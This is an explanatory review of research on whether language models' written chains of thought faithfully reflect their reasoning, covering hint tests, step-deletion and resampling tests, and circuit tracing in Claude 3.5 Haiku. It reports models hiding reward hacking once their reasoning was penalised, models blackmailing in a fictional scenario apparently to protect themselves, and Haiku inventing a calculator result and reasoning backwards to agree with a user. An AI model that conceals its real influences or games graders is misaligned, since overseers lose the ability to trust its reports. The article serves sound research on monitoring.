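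OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged the hints it followed fairly often. The GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the group. However, for these and other recent closed models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out acknowledgments that the original contained.

### How much depends on the judge

The replicators could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. In their runs, the model followed wrong hints far less often and acknowledged them far more often. Their results matched across two companies that host the model, so a faulty copy is an unlikely explanation. They could not explain why R1 followed fewer hints.

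The replicators found that the difference in acknowledgement was probably due to the judge model. Chen and colleagues had not published the exact instructions they gave their judge, so the replicators wrote their own and had Claude Opus 4.8 apply them. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original experiment, found far fewer acknowledgements in the same transcripts. Its score was close to the published one, but nobody has established which judge is right.

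Young reports a similar sensitivity to how cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the difficulty is deciding whether reasoning that mentions an opinion also relied on it. If a model writes that the user suggests D, works through the problem for a page and settles on D, two careful readers could disagree about whether the suggestion influenced the answer.

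These errors matter most when true rates are low. If a model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning in 10% of cases and the judge mislabels one case in five in either direction, the measured rate will be 26%. The 25% and 39% figures from 2025 are therefore best treated as one model's judgments of another under particular instructions. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because the same judge reads everything, though it can still be stricter with some kinds of hint than with others.

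### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought by itself does not explain a model's answer. They were responding to the common practice of using this text to interpret the model. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimated that 244 did this, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the task. The conclusion must depend on those steps, so the explanation must not include a step that could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer. The text must also disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness condition makes this definition of faithfulness stricter than the usual one. An expense assistant that truthfully wrote that it approves whatever this taxi company sends would fail the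 soundness condition, because the reason is a bad one.

Some of the evidence from Arcuschin and colleagues doesn't involve hints. They recorded models that made a mistake in one step and used the correct value later without comment. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the right one must have come from some computation that the text leaves out. A careful reader can catch this kind of gap without running an experiment.

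Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A few sentences can only summarise a network's computation. A summary that omits a real influence is incomplete, but it is unfaithful only if it misreports what the model did. They also warn that developers who treat omission as unfaithfulness may end up training models to mention hints, which is easier than training them to report their reasoning accurately.

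The study first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. In every combination, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. It then applied two other tests to those texts, one that deletes the reasoning and one that trains the model to forget individual steps. A text passed a test if the answer changed, and for some models more than half passed at least one. So the written steps can affect an answer even when they leave out the hint.

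### Asking many times

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument uses a measure they call faithful@k. They reason that if a model omits the hint only because it is summarising, some of its other attempts at the same question should mention it. If the omission is genuine unfaithfulness, more attempts should make no difference.

They sampled 128 responses to each hinted question. Let n be the number of responses that gave the hinted answer and c the number of those that also acknowledged the hint. The measure is the chance that at least one of k responses, drawn at random from the n, contains an acknowledgement:

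faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance of drawing k responses that all omit the hint.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small model Gemma 3 scored close to 90% at k = 16. Scores for Meta's two Llama models also rose with k but stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava see this contrast as support for their measure, because a score that rose for every hint would not distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a formatting mark, as worth mentioning.

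The experiment supports less than Zaman and Srivastava claim. Suppose that 40 responses to a question give the hinted answer and only 4 of them acknowledge the hint. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%. The score would rise in the same way whether the model left out the hint for lack of space or for some other reason, so a high score shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint but not why it usually doesn't. They also suggest that tight limits on length explain much of the omission, but they increased the number of responses rather than the length of each one, because models given more room may still stop early. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, which also counts against a simple shortage of space.

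The measure has a practical use. If the expense firm suspects that the vendor's name is influencing an approval, it can run the same claim sixteen times and search the explanations for a mention of the name. It would have a good chance of finding one if the influence behaves like the professor's opinion did in Gemma. The firm would then know that the influence exists, but any explanations that left it out would still be incomplete. If the influence behaves like the black squares, rerunning the claim would help little.

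### What an omission shows

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought need not match the internal computation one to one, provided it gives enough insight for the task. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they recommend using several kinds of test together. The two sides still disagree about whether leaving out a hint is a tolerable gap.

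In the hint test, reasoning that omits the hint is usually a poor guide to what the model would answer without it, because researchers keep a case only if adding the hint changed the answer. If the hint is a professor's remark that the answer is D, someone who reads a derivation ending in D, with no mention of the professor, would expect the model to answer D without the remark too. That prediction would be wrong, except in the few cases where the answer changed by chance. Calling the reasoning incomplete doesn't make it more useful for predicting what the model will do when circumstances change.

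Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted hint does not prove that the written steps were made up after the decision. Suppose the expense assistant writes out both checks but does not mention that the vendor's name changed its decision. It may have made both checks and also given the name some weight, or it may have ignored the checks. A hint test would give both cases the same score. If the firm forbids any reliance on the vendor's name, it has found a violation in either case. If it requires only that the assistant make the two checks, it still doesn't know whether that happened, and it has to test whether the decision depends on the written steps.

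An acknowledged influence is easier to use because it gives the firm a specific suspicion to test. There is no obvious reason why a model would report a false influence that makes it look worse, but judges disagree about whether a model used a hint it mentions.

### Training that changes what a model writes

How often models acknowledge using hints also depends on what developers reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting hints was rewarded, models used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers in general made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the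 improvement then levelled off.

Google described a more direct effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model can also reduce such a penalty by no longer writing about them.

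*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in the use of suspicious words, not in the number of hacks or even the number that the model discussed openly. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that hacks increased in line with the telltale features, to 126. Then silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to about 80. This calculation is rough because Google measured features of solutions and didn't count hacks. Still, anyone who monitored the run by searching for suspicious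 words would have seen a steep improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be elsewhere. But in a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

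If a developer penalised a model for mentioning the vendor's name in its reasoning, the model could stop mentioning the name but still give the same approvals. The expense firm should ask whether the developer's training ever graded the model's reasoning before being reassured by a lack of suspicious reasoning.

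## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Suppose the expense assistant writes that $180 is below the $200 limit and that the receipt matches, and then approves the claim. A hint test cannot show whether those two sentences affected the approval. The firm can learn more by changing the sentences and asking for the decision again. If the decision doesn't depend on them, it should stay the same.

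*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the truncation and corruption tests in the table below, and later researchers added the others.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning off after a given step | How often the early answer matches the final one | The model had not settled the answer by then | The model had settled it, or can do without the rest |
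| Deletion | Removes one step and keeps the others | How often the answer changes | The other steps were not enough | The model ignored the step, or the others made up for it |
| Corruption | Puts an error into one step | How often the answer changes, or how far confidence falls | The model read the step and the error carried through | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error |
| Resampling | Has the model rewrite everything from a given step onward, many times | How the mix of final answers shifts | The step steers the answer | The model gets there by other routes, or restates the step later |

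### Cutting the reasoning short and adding errors

Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. For each chain, the researchers asked the model to answer with none of it, then with only the first sentence, and so on up to the full chain. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with the full chain and with no chain differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time.

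To add errors, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning with a mistake in it, and the first model continued from there. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. In the reasoning, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model clearly used the altered figure here, because it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

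Replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation that more tokens give the model does not seem to explain why a chain helps. Paraphrasing the chain did little harm to accuracy.

A model's reliance on its chain depends partly on how hard it finds the question. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger model did. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across languages, with higher faithfulness scores in languages with fewer resources. A current model can compare $180 with $200 without writing anything, so the firm should expect many unchanged answers on simple claims.

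### Deleting one step at a time

Deleting part of a model's written reasoning requires no access to its internals, so outsiders can run this test on commercial systems. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split each response into sentences, removed one, and asked the model to answer again using the question and the remaining sentences. On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6-R wrote about six sentences per question and answered 93.4% correctly. Removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.7% of the time.

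Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it looks like a derivation but does no work. They also gave the model one sentence at a time, and 88.9% of the single sentences led to the original answer. Their overall score combines the two rates:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer, and sufficiency is the share of single sentences that recover the answer on their own. The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), on a scale from 0 to 1. For Claude on the medical questions, it is 0.017 × (1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.002.

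Both rates have a more ordinary explanation. The question stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model that knows the medicine could answer it afresh whichever sentences remained. The last sentence may also state the answer. In the paper's opening example, the last of eleven steps names the diagnosis and the correct option, so the answer is still in the text after the third step is deleted. The published method does not mention removing such sentences, although Lanham and colleagues had already noted that their model's reasoning chains almost always ended by stating the answer.

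### When either of two steps is enough

Even if the testers removed the conclusion, a step could matter although deleting it changes nothing. Suppose a taxi company bills $450 without a receipt, and the assistant writes two findings:

- **A:** $450 is above the $200 limit.
- **B:** The claim has no receipt.

Suppose the assistant decides only from sentences A and B and refuses if either names a fault. If the firm deletes just one of them, the assistant still refuses because of the other. If the firm deletes both, it approves. The necessity rate is therefore 0%, even though the refusal depended entirely on the written findings.

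Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if k separate routes each lead to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a necessity rate of 0.1% when it classified reviews as positive or negative. They take this to imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But the taxi claim has only two routes and a necessity rate of zero, because removing a step from one route leaves the other intact. Their inequality also implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000.

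The paper's own experiments suggest that redundancy affects the score. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when artificial reviews had one clear cue, and 35% of the time when they mixed praise with criticism. The same model's steps look much more decorative when they all point the same way than when they conflict.

Testers could delete steps in combination, but a chain of six sentences already allows 63 different deletions, and each further sentence roughly doubles that number. Zaman and Srivastava avoid testing every combination by replacing the whole chain with three dots, which shows whether the text as a whole affected the answer but not which steps did.

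### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with all of them altered. They alter a step by slightly changing its numbers, and they make the model answer immediately after the step. Let y be the model's answer after its full chain, s the step and C the steps before it, with s′ and C′ as the altered versions. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is

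TTS(s) = ½ × ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

The first difference is large when the answer depends on the step even though the earlier steps are correct. The second is large when the step can correct the answer despite errors in the earlier steps.

In the taxi example, suppose the chance of refusal is 95% if at least one finding is intact and 5% if neither is. For B, the first difference is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and the second is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so B scores their average, 0.45. Single deletion would have given it zero. A scores 0.90, because nothing comes before it and the model has to answer before B appears. Both findings play the same role in the decision, so their scores differ only because of their order.

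Zhao and colleagues applied the score to three small open models. One was a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen-2.5. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7.

The 0.7 threshold is stricter than it looks because a step can pass only if both differences are above 0.4. The step must therefore affect the answer both when the earlier steps are sound and when they are not. This excludes B, and also any step that the answer needs together with an earlier one. For example, if approval requires both a valid amount and a valid receipt, and the earlier finding is wrong, the later one can't change the outcome, so the second difference is zero. A threshold of 0.3 would admit both kinds of step when their effect is strong, but only 6.4% of steps passed even that, so most steps had little measurable effect on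 an immediate answer.

Some of the low-scoring steps were self-checks, where a model writes something like "Wait, let me re-evaluate". About 12% of self-checks in the Qwen model and 21% in another model, Nemotron, scored below 0.005. In some cases, the model gave the wrong answer after the researchers altered the numbers before a self-check, even though they left the correct self-check in place. A written self-check is therefore weak evidence that the model would have caught a mistake.

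### Where steps stop mattering

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how far a corrupted step reduces a model's confidence. They use logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They corrupt one step, remove everything after it, and compare the correct answer's lead over its best rival with the lead after the full, clean chain:

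LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD with clean chain − LD with corrupted chain) / |LD with clean chain|

LD is the logit difference, and NLDD stands for Normalized Logit Difference Decay. S is the typical spread of the model's logits. Ye and colleagues include S to make models comparable, but it cancels out of the second formula, so it is dividing by the clean lead that makes them comparable. If the lead falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If corruption increases the lead, NLDD is negative.

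The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, using only questions that the models got right. On school mathematics, the Llama and DeepSeek models scored above 96. On logic puzzles, Google's Gemma 2 was 99% accurate but scored −52.5, which means that damaging its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. They place it at 70–85% of the chain's length and report that later steps have little or negative effect. Their results for individual models range more widely, from step 5 of 8 (63%) to step 16 of 16 (100%). In two of the nine combinations of model and task, the peak was the last step, so no steps came after it. Any series of scores has a highest point, so this definition yields a horizon even where the effect of later steps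 doesn't drop off.

The reason for a drop in the score is also uncertain. When the researchers corrupt step 7 of 8, the first six steps remain intact and may already settle the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the earlier steps settled the answer or that the model didn't rely on the corrupted step. In the first case, cutting the end of a chain might save money without harming accuracy, but that would not show that the model ignores what it writes there.

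### Resampling the rest of the chain

Forcing a model to answer right after a step misses any effect that the step has through later text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore return to the point just before a sentence and let the model write the rest 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final answers with those from runs that start with the original sentence. If p(a) is the share of runs without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's importance is

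importance = sum over answers of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets contain each answer in the same proportion. Suppose the expense assistant approves a claim in 90% of runs with a sentence and in 50% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion parameters. When they forced the model to answer immediately, sentences containing calculations had the largest effect. When they resampled, sentences that set a plan or backtracked mattered more. This is likely because a model that has a plan will do the necessary arithmetic in almost any run, so replacing one calculation changes little, while replacing the plan can change the steps that follow. In the expense case, "I'll check the receipt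 next" could matter more than the sentence reporting that the receipt matches.

The method is expensive. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one solution would take about 14,400 continuations.

A model can also restate an idea after a tester removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the idea no longer returns and count the attempts. They then compare the original outcomes with those of runs in which the idea never returns. They tested four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI blackmails someone, apparently to protect itself. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, though someone reading the transcripts would probably have taken them as the motive. Sentences that formed a plan had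 a larger effect.

However, runs in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. If the expense assistant never mentions the receipt again, it may already have found another reason to refuse. The comparison would then wrongly attribute the difference to the missing sentence.

### Which models depend on their chains

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Distilled reasoning models, which developers train on the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. Instruction-tuned models did so in 25% of cases, and reasoning models trained directly with reinforcement learning in 24%. Bogdan and colleagues' findings and Zhao and colleagues' Qwen results come from distilled models, so they may not carry over to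 the models most firms use.

In the latest version of their paper, which covers 16 models, Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the answer depend on individual steps. Their evidence includes necessity rates of 91–93% on mathematics for two DeepSeek-R1 models. But both models were distilled versions of R1, so the result fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding at least as well.

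The other main evidence comes from OpenAI's o4-mini, and its figures look wrong. When it classified reviews as positive or negative, deleting one sentence from its written steps changed its answer 88.3% of the time, and a single sentence recovered the answer only 1.6% of the time. The review was always in the prompt, and even guessing would have recovered the answer about half the time. Empty or unreadable replies would explain this if the software counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault in a news-sorting task. After they corrected how their software read answers, Claude's necessity rate on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

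### Whether the edit changes the computation

A model may process an edited chain of thought differently from one it wrote itself. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios involving blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on what the models did. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An edit that has no effect may therefore show only that the inserted text didn't fit.

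A model can also notice an error and work around it. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini injected errors into the reasoning of eleven frontier models and found that in roughly a fifth of trials the answer did not depend on the written reasoning. The models could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand, so they had not missed it, and they may have recognised the error. An assistant that reads "$180 is above the $200 limit" in its own notes ought to disregard it, but a corruption test would treat that as a sign that the reasoning was decorative.

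Deletion has a related problem. If the firm removes the sentence about the receipt, the assistant can look at the receipt again and make the comparison without writing it down. If it still approves the claim, that doesn't show whether it relied on the sentence in the first run. An edit can also create a new dependence. An assistant that had approved a claim because of the vendor's name might still refuse it after reading an inserted note that the receipt is missing.

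Basu and Chakraborty offer a proof that their score measures causal effects, but the proof assumes that the model treats the shortened text as a genuine chain of thought. They call this assumption the key limitation. Resampling comes closest to meeting it, because the model writes the replacement text itself.

### What produced the written step

Even a clear positive result shows only that the answer depends on the written step. Suppose a familiar taxi company bills $450. The assistant writes "the amount is within the limit" because it recognises the vendor, then approves the claim because of that sentence. If the firm testing the assistant changes the sentence to "the amount is above the limit", the assistant rejects the claim. The decision depends on the written step, even though the assistant never compared the bill with the limit.

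Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave parts of it to the same model without the hint. In most cases, the more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had shaped the steps, which then influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that reasoning that did not mention a hint could still guide a distilled model towards the hinted answer.

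The firm can test the earlier link, between the facts and the sentence, by changing the amount or the limit and checking whether the sentence changes correctly. If, regardless of the vendor, the assistant writes "within the limit" for $180 and "above the limit" for $450, its sentence at least depends on the right facts. The test doesn't show how the assistant arrives at the sentence, because that happens in its activations before it writes the first word.

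## Tracing intermediate steps inside the network

To find out how the expense assistant arrived at "within the limit", someone has to follow the calculation through its activations. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this, which it calls circuit tracing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how it works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. The method has five stages:

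1. Train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate part of the model using units that people can label.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the part it imitates, which gives a replacement model.
3. Calculate how much each unit influenced the others on one prompt, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that hardly affected the output.
5. Change activations in the original model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

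### From neurons to features

After attention, each layer of a language model applies a block of neurons to the list of numbers at each position. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Roughly speaking, if the sum is high enough, the neuron adds its own pattern to the list.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot give each one a single label. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If one neuron responded to taxi companies, Portuguese verbs and closing brackets, an auditor who saw it activate on an expense claim would learn very little.

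A transcoder imitates a block of neurons with a much larger number of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit detects one pattern in the activations, and researchers call it a feature because the pattern often matches a concept. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output at that layer and every later one. If y(ℓ) is the true output of the neurons at layer ℓ, the transcoder's estimate is

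ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and the matrix W(k→ℓ) converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training minimises

sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + sparsity penalty

The squared term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the neurons. The penalty grows with the number and strength of active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could imitate the neurons well by spreading each concept over many units again.

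The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. It was an imperfect copy, with a normalised error of about 22%. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes.

A simpler design trains a separate transcoder for each layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a signal that persists through the network then tends to reappear as a new feature at every layer. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer.

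The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may leave out part of what the model does. In the single-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and this interaction is missing from the cross-layer graph. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

### The replacement model

The researchers then replace the neurons with the transcoder and leave the attention layers unchanged. When they did this to a small 18-layer model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, on text where the original was right but not very confident.

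To study a particular prompt, researchers make the copy match the original model exactly on that prompt. They run the original model, record how much the transcoder's output differs at each layer and position, and add the difference back. Each correction becomes an error node, which nobody can label or trace to a cause. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and hold them fixed.

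The corrections force the corrected model to produce exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, whatever the features do. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way, and a reader should check how large the corrections are.

### The attribution graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

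contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight depends on how well the pattern that s writes matches the pattern that t detects. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. If a "state" feature and an error node contribute 1 each, the total is 8, and three quarters of it comes from "Dallas".

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output along every path. They ignore the sign of each contribution and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled contributions, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. The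 total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output "Austin" takes 50% of its input from "say Austin" features, 30% from "Texas" features and 20% directly from "Dallas" features. If the "say Austin" features take 60% of their own input from "Texas", the influence of "Texas" on the output is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60.

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand. For example, they put several features about Texan places and laws into one box marked "Texas". The diagrams in the papers are simpler still, and Lindsey and colleagues describe these simplifications as subjective.

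### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing a group of features in the original model's activations. To suppress a group, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than switching it off. They choose the labels and groups before they measure the effects.

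Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and changes in features before that layer therefore cannot contradict the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's output as the most important test. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are probably larger than an arbitrarily chosen layer would give.

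They also ran a broader check, comparing the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order. In another test, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models responded in similar directions, but the differences grew over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

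### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the beginning of a sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", with some contribution from "state". Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then promoted the output "Austin", both directly and through a group labelled "say Austin".

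The researchers suppressed each group in turn by setting it to minus two times its normal value. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Group suppressed | Most likely next words |
| --- | --- |
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Texas | No clear answer; Austin falls to 6% |
| capital | Texas (66%) |
| say a capital | Texas (76%) |
| state | Austin (91%) |

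These effects fit the graph. With "Dallas" suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. When "say a capital" was suppressed instead, it still produced something Texan but not a capital. Suppressing "state" made little difference, so that part of the question contributed less than the wording suggests.

A more specific test was to replace the intermediate step. The researchers took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" at twice its usual strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although Dallas was still in the prompt. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but only at eight times their usual strength.

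The swap is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital. If "Texas" had been active but played no part in the answer, replacing it with another place would not have made the model answer with that place's capital.

But the graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning existed alongside "shortcut" reasoning. The model did follow the intended steps, but the shortcut also pushed it towards the same answer.

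The experiments do not measure how much each route contributed. Suppressing "Dallas" disrupts both routes. Suppressing "Texas" leaves the direct link in place, but a setting of minus two pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing the step. The fall to 6% therefore doesn't show what the direct link could have done alone.

An expense assistant might work in the same way. On a $180 claim from a familiar taxi company, the vendor's name and a comparison with the $200 limit could both push towards approval. A trace would show the comparison, and suppressing it might change the decision, but an auditor who stopped there would miss the influence of the vendor's name. On a $450 claim from the same company, the comparison would push towards rejection while the name still pushed towards approval, and the decision would depend on which was stronger.

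### A diagnosis the model had not written

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate step when Haiku answered a medical question. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes. When they asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, Haiku chose visual disturbances.

The patient's details had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the question. These features promoted symptoms that would help confirm the diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder whose features had also been active in the graph.

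A doctor would probably recognise this as sensible reasoning, but it was a textbook case. In a less clear case, about a tired and breathless man, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good way to distinguish two possible heart problems, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

### Three ways to arrive at an eight

Tracing can also test a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to calculate 5 × √0.64 and 5 × cos(23423), each rounded down to a whole number. The model can find the square root but cannot calculate the cosine directly. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer to the second question is 3.

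They used the cosine question twice, once with a suggested answer from the user and once without. In all three runs, the model wrote an 8 as the first digit after a decimal point, but the traces were different:

- **Faithful:** The user said they had worked out the square-root question by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that √0.64 = 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the graph, features for "64" and for taking a square root led to the 8.
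- **Invented:** The user asked the cosine question without suggesting an answer. Haiku wrote that a calculator gave −0.8939 and answered −5. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess.
- **Worked backwards:** The user said they had got 4 for the cosine question. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, which it said confirmed the user's result. In the graph, the 4 from the user's message and the 5 from the question fed features for dividing by 5, and these produced the 0.8.

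The evidence for invention is the weakest of the three, because Haiku could have done a calculation in parts of the network that the graph leaves out. However, Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false.

In the backwards case, the researchers suppressed the five groups of features on the path one at a time. Without suppression, the model gave 8 a 67% probability of being the next digit after "0.". Suppressing any one group lowered this to 9% or less. In three of the five tests, 4 became the most likely digit, with a probability of at least 80%. This is consistent with the model copying the user's answer without dividing it by 5, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

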